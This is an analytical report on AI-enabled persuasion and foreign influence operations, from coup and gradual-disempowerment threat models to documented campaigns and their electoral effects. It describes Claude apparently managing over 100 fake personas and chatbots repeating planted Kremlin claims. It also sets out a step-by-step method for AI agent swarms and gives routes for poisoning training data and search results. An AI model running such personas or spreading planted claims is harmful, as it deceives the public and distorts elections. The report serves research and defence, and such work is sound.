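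Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, also give persuasion a supporting role. They list it with hacking, weapons design and strategic planning among the abilities that could help a small group seize power if nobody else had AI as good. They are mainly concerned that AI systems could replace the many people whose cooperation coups have always required.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without any coup or conspiracy. In their view, governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Some oil-rich states already have less reason to serve their citizens because they can fund themselves without taxing them. If AI did most of the work, many more states could become like them.

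Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies that profit from replacing workers use their money to influence policy and public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let them replace more workers, which gives them more money to spend on influence. The researchers compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent decades trying to influence both governments and public attitudes. They add that AI could test huge numbers of political messages and ideologies and spread the most successful ones faster than societies learn to resist them.

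These arguments are in tension, because the more AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials, the less rulers need anyone's consent and the less persuasion matters to them. Persuasion would be most valuable during the transition, while the public could still vote, strike or refuse orders. Its effects might need to last only a few years, until rulers no longer needed the public's consent, so the evidence that opinions drift back is a weaker objection to these scenarios than to Kunievsky's model.

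### Why the public might push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. They treat the public as a passive audience, but people who feel threatened by a technology tend to organise against it. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. People may also resist simply because they feel someone is trying to limit their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

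Recent politics gives this objection some support. In 2026, voters rejected AI data centres in nearly every ballot measure on them, despite the industry's heavy political spending. The historical examples are less encouraging, since the Luddites lost and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The fact that people resist doesn't show that they will succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect that companies and countries that refuse to adopt AI will fall behind those that adopt it, and that surveillance will make protest harder. Neither side has evidence on whether resistance would overcome these pressures once AI could do most jobs.

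Jedlička argues more convincingly that entrenchment in the United States, the European Union or China wouldn't automatically spread to the others, because they have different laws, labour protections and degrees of state control. A group that controlled American AI companies would still face foreign governments with their own models. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, since one of its reasons for expecting entrenched power to last is that a single dominant state would have no outside rivals. That case is weaker while several powers remain.

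Distrust could protect people too, but as DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment showed, it also makes them less open to sound corrections. If citizens came to distrust every AI system, a government would find it harder to indoctrinate them, but a journalist who used AI to expose that government would also find it harder to convince them.

State control over what AI may tell people, the obvious remedy, could make entrenchment easier. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government able to protect its citizens from harmful messages would also have great power over how those citizens understand the world. Germany's democratic government had good reasons for keeping extremists off the radio, but when Hitler came to power in January 1933, he took over a broadcasting system in which the government already decided who could speak.

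## How foreign influence operations use AI

Governments seldom control another country's schools or broadcasters, so some try to reach people there through influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shape opinion or politics. Investigations from 2025 and 2026 show operators using AI in almost every part of this work. They mostly use it for writing, translation and paperwork, and much less for the kind of long conversation in which AI has out-persuaded human experts.

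### Two operations exposed in October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. Operators in Russia ran one of them, which targeted Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they set up a Social Research Center that claimed to study India's relations with the region. They recruited local people to do the research, and OpenAI believes these people worked in good faith without knowing who employed them. Lautman (2026) adds in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators paid salaries under the false name Mia Clark, and that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

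The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, though they also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

The operators' most successful trick hardly needed AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested refusing entry to Bandera's supporters. OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to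 write reports to their superiors and less often to make fake material.

The Iranian campaign used AI more directly. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. One or two good writers could have managed that pace of six or seven articles a month without AI, but AI made the English convincing. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago.

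The operators deceived fewer editors than the number of articles suggests. The Middle East Monitor alone published at least 21 of the articles, and another persona posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without staff reviewing the post first.

### What AI does at each stage

| Stage | What operators have used AI for | Human limit it eases |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Drafting proposals and campaign plans | Time of experienced staff |
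| Content | Articles, comments, images, forged documents | Shortage of writers and fluent speakers |
| False identities | Profile pictures, writing in an invented person's voice | Effort of keeping many characters distinct |
| Distribution | Pitches to editors, code for managing accounts | Shortage of programmers |
| Conversation | Replies to strangers, recruitment emails | Time needed to answer each person |
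| Monitoring | Summaries of online activity, designs for surveillance systems, status reports | Shortage of analysts and clerks |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, shortly before she became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead despite the refusal.

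Another user, linked to the Russian network Rybar, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The proposal included recruiting local agents and organising large events. The user's most ambitious project had a budget of up to $600,000 a year. AI can improve a proposal like this, but it doesn't make the agents or the events much cheaper. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the plans.

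Language used to limit which countries an operator could target convincingly. In one operation that OpenAI describes, a user who received instructions in Russian produced English articles for African news sites. In another, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, Russian speakers and a contractor in Pakistan generated comments in Argentinian Spanish. They also used ChatGPT to translate the instructions they sent each other. AI therefore also makes it easier for an operator to hire cheap labour abroad, because the workers don't need to speak the operator's language.

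AI can also help influence operations publish more. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. But they warn that models still perform unevenly in African languages, and that grammatical text may not persuade people in a particular political culture. The tools that platforms use to find fake accounts and hate speech also perform unevenly in these languages, so their speakers aren't necessarily safer.

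Operators can fill a website without AI by copying articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian operation that used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts promoting the website of the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere.

**False identities.** The Burke Institute also used the reputations of real people. Its list of affiliates included at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, who had never heard of the institute, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The operation in Africa instead invented an academic, "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose byline appeared on 53 articles. Nobody could trace his doctorate, and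 his photograph was of a Russian law student.

AI is more useful for inventing many ordinary people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who probably worked at a private Chinese company serving provincial governments. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and as Chinese immigrants, including students, mothers and investors. Posing as some of these immigrants, they wrote to a YouTuber, urging a former Chinese police officer to criticise the United States.

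AI has helped foreign influence operations least with getting people to see their material. Early in OpenAI's work on influence operations, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation, but operators still need a credible way to put the content in front of people.

In the Rybar case, a user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most viewed post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The posts differed in wording, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the account matters far more to a post's reach than who or what wrote the text.

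An operator can buy or build popular accounts, pay influencers, or plant stories in established media. In the October 2026 cases, planted stories appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* finds that AI has made operations cheaper and quicker to expand, but that some mass-produce poor content that gets almost no engagement.

The documented operations rarely hold long conversations with the people they want to influence. The Burke Institute's operators generated replies to Substack users that typically asked them to follow the institute. Chinese accounts drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts that resembled attempts to recruit them. Neither is much like the 14-minute debates in the persuasion experiments.

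Criminals have gone further than influence operations in their use of AI. OpenAI also describes a scam run from Cambodia in which advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Staff then used ChatGPT to continue the romance on Telegram and press the men for money. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time. Incentives may explain the difference, since one victim can be worth thousands of dollars to a scammer, while ordinary campaigning costs roughly $100 per changed vote.

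Operators also use AI to watch their targets and report on their own work. A Chinese user described in the June 2026 report asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by selected people and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. Other operators asked for summaries of what their Telegram channels had posted.

These internal reports are valuable evidence, but the people who wrote them had reasons to exaggerate. The Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they hadn't caused. The Chinese user described 300 operators in one province, thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics, but OpenAI could match only some of this to activity online. If the staffing figure is roughly right, the operation there still used a large human workforce alongside AI.

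### Writing for chatbots

Operators can also try to influence what other people's chatbots say. Researchers often call this LLM grooming, after "large language model". Planted text can reach a chatbot's users in two ways:

1. A company collects the text from the web and trains its next model on it.
2. A chatbot finds the text in a web search while answering a question.

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected case of a foreign influence operation publishing text for AI companies to collect. It is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram posts in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) infers the network's purpose from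 its design: hundreds of sites carry the same articles, the pages are awkward to read, and few people visit. The articles therefore appear to be meant mainly for the programs that collect text for AI companies. The paper also argues that AI-driven campaigns could expand such efforts.

That inference is plausible but not conclusive. An operator who reports to a distant boss might also publish millions of articles because the number looks impressive.

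Tests of how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims have given very different results. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found false claims in 5% of answers from four chatbots and references to the network's sites in 8%, mostly in answers about obscure subjects that better sources had barely covered. NewsGuard also used some leading and deliberately manipulative questions, which probably raised its figure. Both tests used models that are now old.

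Alyukov and colleagues propose a cause similar to the one in Japan, where chatbots relied on the Communist Party's newspaper because the major papers blocked AI. A few pages could dominate the search results on a subject that reputable outlets have ignored, while even many articles may have little effect on one they cover well.

Influence through training data is harder to observe, because a chatbot can't cite the text that shaped it, but there is some evidence that it can work. Research by Waight and colleagues, described in Schroeder and colleagues' paper on Africa, found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets. Training open-weight models further on this material made them more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. A government that controls its domestic press can influence foreign models without a covert operation, simply because that press produces so much text.

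### The GoLaxy documents

Nearly 400 pages of internal documents leaked in 2025 show what GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, hoped to build. According to the documents, which Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described, GoLaxy's system collects social media posts, builds profiles of individuals, and uses AI, including a DeepSeek model, to write messages that suit them. Realistic false personas then deliver the messages.

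The documents describe work by GoLaxy aimed at Hong Kong and at Taiwan's 2024 election. They also show that the company had gathered data on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The researchers didn't find evidence that GoLaxy had run a campaign in the United States. The company denied building a bot network or working on elections.

Leaked documents can reveal intentions that no AI company or social network would see, but a firm's internal papers may describe what it wants to sell rather than what works. The emphasis on profiles calls for caution, since personal data has added little to AI's persuasiveness in experiments. Detailed files on politicians might be more useful for deciding whom to approach or pressure.

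### The forecast of AI swarms

The *Science* article's main prediction is that operators will move from using AI as a writing tool to running "swarms" of AI agents. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of agents that have persistent identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents also need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

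Such a swarm might work as follows:

1. The agents map an online community and identify its beliefs and influential members.
2. Each agent joins as a different person and behaves like an ordinary member, possibly for months.
3. The agents introduce the same idea in different words and appear to agree with one another independently.
4. They measure the response, keep the versions that work, and try again.

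People judge an idea partly by how many others seem to hold it. That is reasonable when those others reached their conclusions separately, but sixty accounts under one operator are no better evidence than one person. A swarm of such accounts could therefore change opinions without good arguments, by making readers see a consensus that doesn't exist. Varying the accounts' wording and posting times would also defeat detectors that look for accounts behaving too much alike.

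Schroeder and colleagues say that these harms depend on conditions such as whether platforms reward coordinated posting, and that people might respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on professional journalism. In their later paper on Africa, they say there is no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They divide AI's possible roles into four levels, which makes it easier to compare the forecast with what has been documented.

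| Level | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use AI to write, translate or vary messages | Many documented cases |
| Coordinated personas | Many accounts keep different identities, but people largely direct them | Several documented cases |
| Adaptive campaigns | Agents respond to engagement and coordinate with less supervision | Partial signs |
| Goal-revising swarms | Agents also change their intermediate goals and divide up the work | Prediction only |

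The clearest partial sign of autonomous swarms is a case Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a firm selling influence to several clients used Claude to manage more than 100 false personas. Besides writing the personas' comments, Claude chose when each account should comment, like or share. People still designed the personas and set the aims, so this was well short of an autonomous swarm.

A covert experiment on Reddit by Zurich researchers showed that AI accounts could pass as people and change minds in a real forum. But the accounts acted separately, in a community whose members had asked for counterarguments. Nobody has publicly tested whether a group of agents can create a false consensus among people who aren't looking for debate.

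The largest obstacle to the forecast coming true is reaching an audience, because new accounts start with no followers and platforms often remove them. The Chinese user said the campaign against Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days. A swarm of agents might solve this problem by spending months gaining followers at little cost, but enough of its accounts would have to survive that long.

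Schroeder and colleagues expect influence operations in the near future to combine people and AI, which they call "cyborg" propaganda. AI would produce and test the messages, and influencers, activists or ordinary supporters would choose some to post from real accounts. This would give the operator real followers and local knowledge, which AI has been worst at supplying. Such an operation would also be hard to tell from a genuine campaign whose supporters share talking points.

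### Commercial and open-weight models

Operators who use a commercial model get good writing without buying hardware, but the company can read their prompts, refuse requests and close their accounts. Running an open-weight model on their own computers avoids these controls. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) gives this as a reason to expect professional operators to prefer local models even when commercial ones write better. Olejnik adds that the design of the false personas seems to matter more than the choice of model.

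Operators use both open-weight and proprietary models. The Chinese user described local teams experimenting with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but relied on ChatGPT to edit reports about secret operations. Two other Chinese operations used ChatGPT to write criticism of American technology policy. OpenAI couldn't determine why they chose an American model. Lautman cites an investigation that found ChatGPT and Claude invoices linked to Politology, a Russian influence network. OpenAI suspects that Politology is connected to the operation in Latin America.

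Some operators combine several companies' models, which limits what any one company can see of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. The user behind "Dr Godsin" asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini.

An AI company can see what its users type, but it has to search the web to find out what they did with the answers. A social network can see accounts, locations and posting patterns, but usually not which model wrote a post. The Godsin investigation, which began with a tip from Meta, combined both kinds of evidence. Journalists with leaked files or invoices can sometimes identify who is paying, which AI companies and social networks can't easily do.

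AI companies that report on influence operations also have their own interests. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on a Chinese campaign against data centres. It also reported on a Chinese campaign against American tariffs and technology policy, which was probably linked to accounts that spread false claims about ChatGPT's security. The evidence of deception appears sound, and OpenAI acknowledged that the campaign against data centres exploited existing public concerns. But an AI company benefits if people associate opposition to data centres with China, so its choice of which cases to publicise deserves some scepticism.

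The public record probably overrepresents careless operators. Linvill told NPR that the Russians used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. Operators who use only local models don't appear in any AI company's logs. If more operators switched to local models, the companies would report fewer cases even if the number of operations was rising. Olejnik wrote in January 2026 that he knew of no agency or platform that systematically identifies large operations relying heavily on AI.

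## What foreign influence operations achieve

Reports on foreign influence operations usually count what the operators published, because that is easiest to count. Output is only one of four measures that people often confuse.

| Measure | What it counts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Posts, articles and videos that the operators publish | An archive of their sites and accounts, or their own files |
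| Reach | Real people who see the material, and how often | Platform records or people's actual feeds, with fake accounts removed |
| Change of opinion | How far those people's views differ from what they would otherwise have been | An experiment, or repeated surveys linked to what each person saw |
| Effect on an election | Votes changed, compared with the winning margin | All of the above, plus evidence that the change lasted and affected votes |

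Russia's operation in the 2016 US presidential election produced a lot of material. At its height, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen Russian material over two years. That figure is an upper limit on reach and doesn't show whether anyone was persuaded.

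### Russian accounts in 2016

The best evidence on persuasion from before the AI era comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts in the users' feeds to test whether people who received more Russian posts changed their views more.

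An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds in the eight months before the election. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, which means much of the audience already supported Donald Trump.

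Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's policy views, their sense of how polarised the candidates were, or their votes. Their best estimate was that exposure moved votes 0.18 points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him.

Even the upper end of that interval would probably not have changed the result. Hillary Clinton would have won if she had also carried Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the states Trump won most narrowly. His largest lead among the three was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. About 21% of American adults used Twitter. If 0.78% of them had switched from Clinton to Trump, and they voted as often as everyone else, the switchers would have made up 0.16% of all voters and changed the lead by about 0.33 points.

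The study can't establish cause, because people who saw many Russian posts differed from those who saw few. It covers only one platform and leaves out Russia's hacking of Democratic emails, which the American press reported at length. It also couldn't have detected small changes in opinion. For nearly all the policy questions, the researchers could rule out only effects above 0.2 standard deviations, about six times the effect that Velez and colleagues measured after eight weeks of hidden argument by an assistant.

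### Propaganda written by AI

AI can now write propaganda about as persuasive as what foreign operators wrote themselves. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles that investigators had linked to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new ones on each subject. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans each read articles on two of the subjects and said whether they agreed with the main claims. The researchers compared these answers with answers on the other four subjects, which the participants had not read about.

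| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The most persuasive of those articles on each subject | 52.7% |

To get the result in the last row, an operator would have to test the articles on readers first. But GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so a shortage of good writers no longer limits what an operation can publish.

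As in most persuasion experiments, the researchers showed participants the material directly. Many of the claims were also obscure. Probably few Americans had a firm view on whether, for example, Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Josh Goldstein, who led the study, told The Debrief that nobody should assume a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real operation that switched to AI. DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian campaign. Until September 2023 it copied articles, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the change because the site accidentally published parts of its instructions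 to the model.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier months, and on a wider range of subjects. The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims, with no significant difference between them. Readers also found the site equally credible.

The operators may have changed other things at the same time, since they had cut output sharply in the two months before. More importantly, Wack and colleagues don't report how many people read the site. Its routine articles probably served mostly to make the site look genuine when it carried an invented story about Ukraine. If so, AI mainly helped by making the site more convincing, and the number of articles is a poor measure of the campaign's influence.

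### Changing the subject

Several of those invented stories did find an audience. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, examined the same campaign, which Microsoft calls Storm-1516. They argue that earlier studies looked for the wrong effect, because an operation can succeed by agenda setting (influencing what people talk about) even if nobody's opinion changes.

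The researchers followed 11 false stories from July 2023 to December 2024, each claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought something extravagant, such as a yacht or a Bugatti. Almost nobody had linked these things to Zelenskyy before, so they could trace each story by its keywords. They compared the four weeks before each story's release with the weeks after it.

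| Share of posts or searches about Zelenskyy | Before | Change in the week of release | Change in the following week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X containing a story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points |
| Posts on X implying that he is corrupt | 10.2% | +6.8 points | No detectable change |
| Google searches containing a story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points |

X had about 525,000 posts about Zelenskyy in an average week, so 7.6% is roughly 40,000 posts. Fake accounts may have written some of them, but removing the accounts with the fewest followers didn't shrink the effect, and the rise in searches suggests that real people were curious. Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly, yet posts implying corruption outnumbered posts debunking the claims by more than 27 to one.

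Each story faded within weeks. Averaged over the 18 months, the 11 releases raised the share of posts about corruption by just under one percentage point. Warren and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have influenced 7% to 10% of discussion of its subjects throughout the period, because it released about one story a week. That estimate assumes its other stories did as well as these 11, but stories like the false one about a president's Bugatti may attract more interest than most.

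This is the strongest evidence that a recent operation reached people outside its own network. It isn't evidence about AI, because the campaign mostly paid influencers to spread its stories. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone's opinion of Zelenskyy changed. Darren Linvill argued in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may assume the conversation reflects what the public believes.

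Some politicians have spread the stories. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the one about yachts while arguing against aid to Ukraine. Vice President JD Vance repeated another of the network's false stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). But Greene had opposed the aid long before the yacht story appeared, and Congress approved a large package in April 2024 anyway. A false story can give politicians another argument for a position they already hold without changing how they vote.

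### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the case people most often cite as proof that online interference can decide a vote. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate friendly to Russia, won the first round on 24 November with 23%. He had declared no campaign spending and had been in single digits in most polls a few weeks earlier.

The president then released summaries of intelligence reports. The summaries described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active for Georgescu in the last two weeks before the vote, and a supporter who had paid roughly $381,000 to TikTok users. They compared the campaign with Russian operations elsewhere but offered little public proof that Russia had directed it.

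On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. It cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", which it said had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage. The court didn't explain what AI had done or estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. The methods in the intelligence summaries were mostly coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's own recommendations, so the known role of AI-generated content is very small.

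Later inquiries complicated the account of foreign interference. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, and that the party's paid messages had ended up helping Georgescu. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said that courts shouldn't annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone and stressed how hard it is to prove that online campaigning changed a result. In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot after the annulment and blamed Russia for a wider interference campaign, but the charges don't establish how many votes that campaign moved.

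Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, who missed the run-off. If TikTok brought him just over a sixth of his 2.1 million votes, and those people would otherwise have stayed at home, it put him in the run-off. His sudden rise makes that plausible. But much of his support evidently had deeper causes than TikTok. He and another nationalist, George Simion, together won about 37% in November. When Romania repeated the election in May 2025 with Georgescu barred, Simion won 41% in the first round, before losing the run-off. Anger at the annulment may have added to that total, so it is also imperfect evidence.

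### Moldova in 2025

Russian interference before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025 is unusually well documented, partly because a BBC reporter joined one of the networks undercover. The network offered people about $170 a month to post propaganda against the pro-European government, and told them to write it with ChatGPT. The BBC found about 90 TikTok accounts that had drawn more than 23 million views since January.

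Moldova has around 2.4 million people, so that is roughly one view per resident per month, if every viewer was in the country. The governing party still won just over 50% of the vote and kept its majority. It might have done better without the campaign, but nobody has published an estimate of the difference. Moldovan authorities had also accused the same network of paying voters in 2024, and the effect of vote buying would be easy to mistake for that of propaganda.

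### The 2026 midterms

American officials and researchers agree that Russia used AI-made material in the 2026 midterms. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms*, citing The New York Times, reports that US intelligence had detected new Russian operations by September. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes invented claims about Democratic candidates, fake posts attributed to real news outlets and altered videos of celebrities. In some of these videos, the celebrities appeared to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that other videos used real people's names and photographs to smear two Democratic candidates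 for the Senate.

China and Iran were active too, but less so. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) adds that although foreign operators had used chatbots to plan large campaigns, it wasn't clear that they had done so for the midterms. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that officials told Congress a wider range of groups was running influence campaigns, including the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, and attributed this to the spread of AI tools.

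On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who doubted the video and asked a chatbot about it could have come away more convinced. Talarico won, but that doesn't show that the video had no effect.

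Tests of the Pravda network's claims suggested that chatbots are most vulnerable on subjects that reliable outlets haven't covered, which may include a story invented days before an election. GDI, a group that studies disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects for its brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI chose subjects where it expected the models to do badly, so the rate for ordinary questions about politics should be far lower. It didn't measure how many people ask chatbots about these subjects.

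Nobody has published an estimate of how many votes foreign material changed in the midterms, and the government is less likely than before to produce one. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between federal agencies, states and technology companies. In 2024, intelligence agencies sometimes warned the public about foreign operations more than once a week. As of September 2026, they planned to issue no such warnings before the election.

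Even a full intelligence report might not establish whether foreign propaganda changed an election result. Matishak cites sources who say a classified review found no evidence of successful foreign interference in the 2024 presidential election, although Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns. Agencies can look for hacked voting systems and intercept operators' messages, but neither shows what voters would have done without the propaganda. In their public report on the 2016 election, the agencies expressly declined to assess Russia's effect on the result.

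### Failed operations or missed effects?

One reading of this record is that most operations fail because they can't find an audience. The evidence from 2016 and many of the cases that AI companies have exposed since then support this reading. An operation without readers gains nothing by publishing 2.4 times as many articles.

Alternatively, the operations may have effects that researchers miss. Warren and colleagues point out that comparing people who saw an operation's posts with people who didn't will miss the effect of a story that spreads by word of mouth. If half the country hears the story about Zelenskyy's yachts from friends or politicians, both groups will include people who know it, and the measured difference between them will shrink even if the story was persuasive. Slow changes are also hard to detect because other events change opinions over the same years. A national survey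 would barely register the effects of an operation aimed at one town or a few officials.

The first reading has more support when it comes to votes. Near a general election, even campaigns that know the voters and can operate openly persuade very few people, and foreign operators have no obvious way to do better. The second reading is right about public attention in the case of at least one foreign campaign. None of these studies measured whether that attention then changes policy or reduces trust in elections, so any claim about those effects is still a guess.

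Researchers could test part of this fairly cheaply by asking the same group of people every week whether they believe an operation's latest false story, along with equally plausible stories that nobody has spread. If belief in the operation's stories rose more than belief in the others, the difference would be an effect of the campaign, regardless of how people had heard the stories.

### The harm in exaggerating

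Overstating what foreign influence operations achieve can help the people who run them. Operators already claim credit for events they didn't cause, and alarmed press coverage gives them something to show their superiors. Warren and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that a fixation on foreign disinformation can make people see enemies behind every dispute and treat dissenters as mouthpieces for foreign spies.

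Claims of interference can also become a reason to reject an election. In a televised address on election threats in the summer of 2026, President Trump alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 vote. He gave no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*. He also accused China of illicitly acquiring 220 million voter files, although Matishak notes that such data is publicly available. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* reports that by October, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees had rehearsed what to do if he cited foreign interference to reject the midterm results.

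Romania shows the same danger, though the concern there was better founded. Its court cancelled the votes of more than nine million people without publishing evidence of how many the campaign had influenced. If a foreign operation is meant to make people doubt their elections, an annulment that the authorities can't fully explain may do more damage than the videos.

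## Laws, company policies and technical safeguards

Romania's court acted after people had voted, when it had no good options left. AI companies and governments can act earlier. A company can hold back a model that persuades too well, turn away political customers or train its models not to mislead. A government can require disclosure or ban some kinds of persuasion. Each measure restrains only some of the people who might misuse AI persuasion, and the people who control the models are the hardest to restrain.

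### What companies look for before release

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they test new models for. In a trial version of its framework from 2023, OpenAI tracked hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously, and graded each from "low" to "critical".

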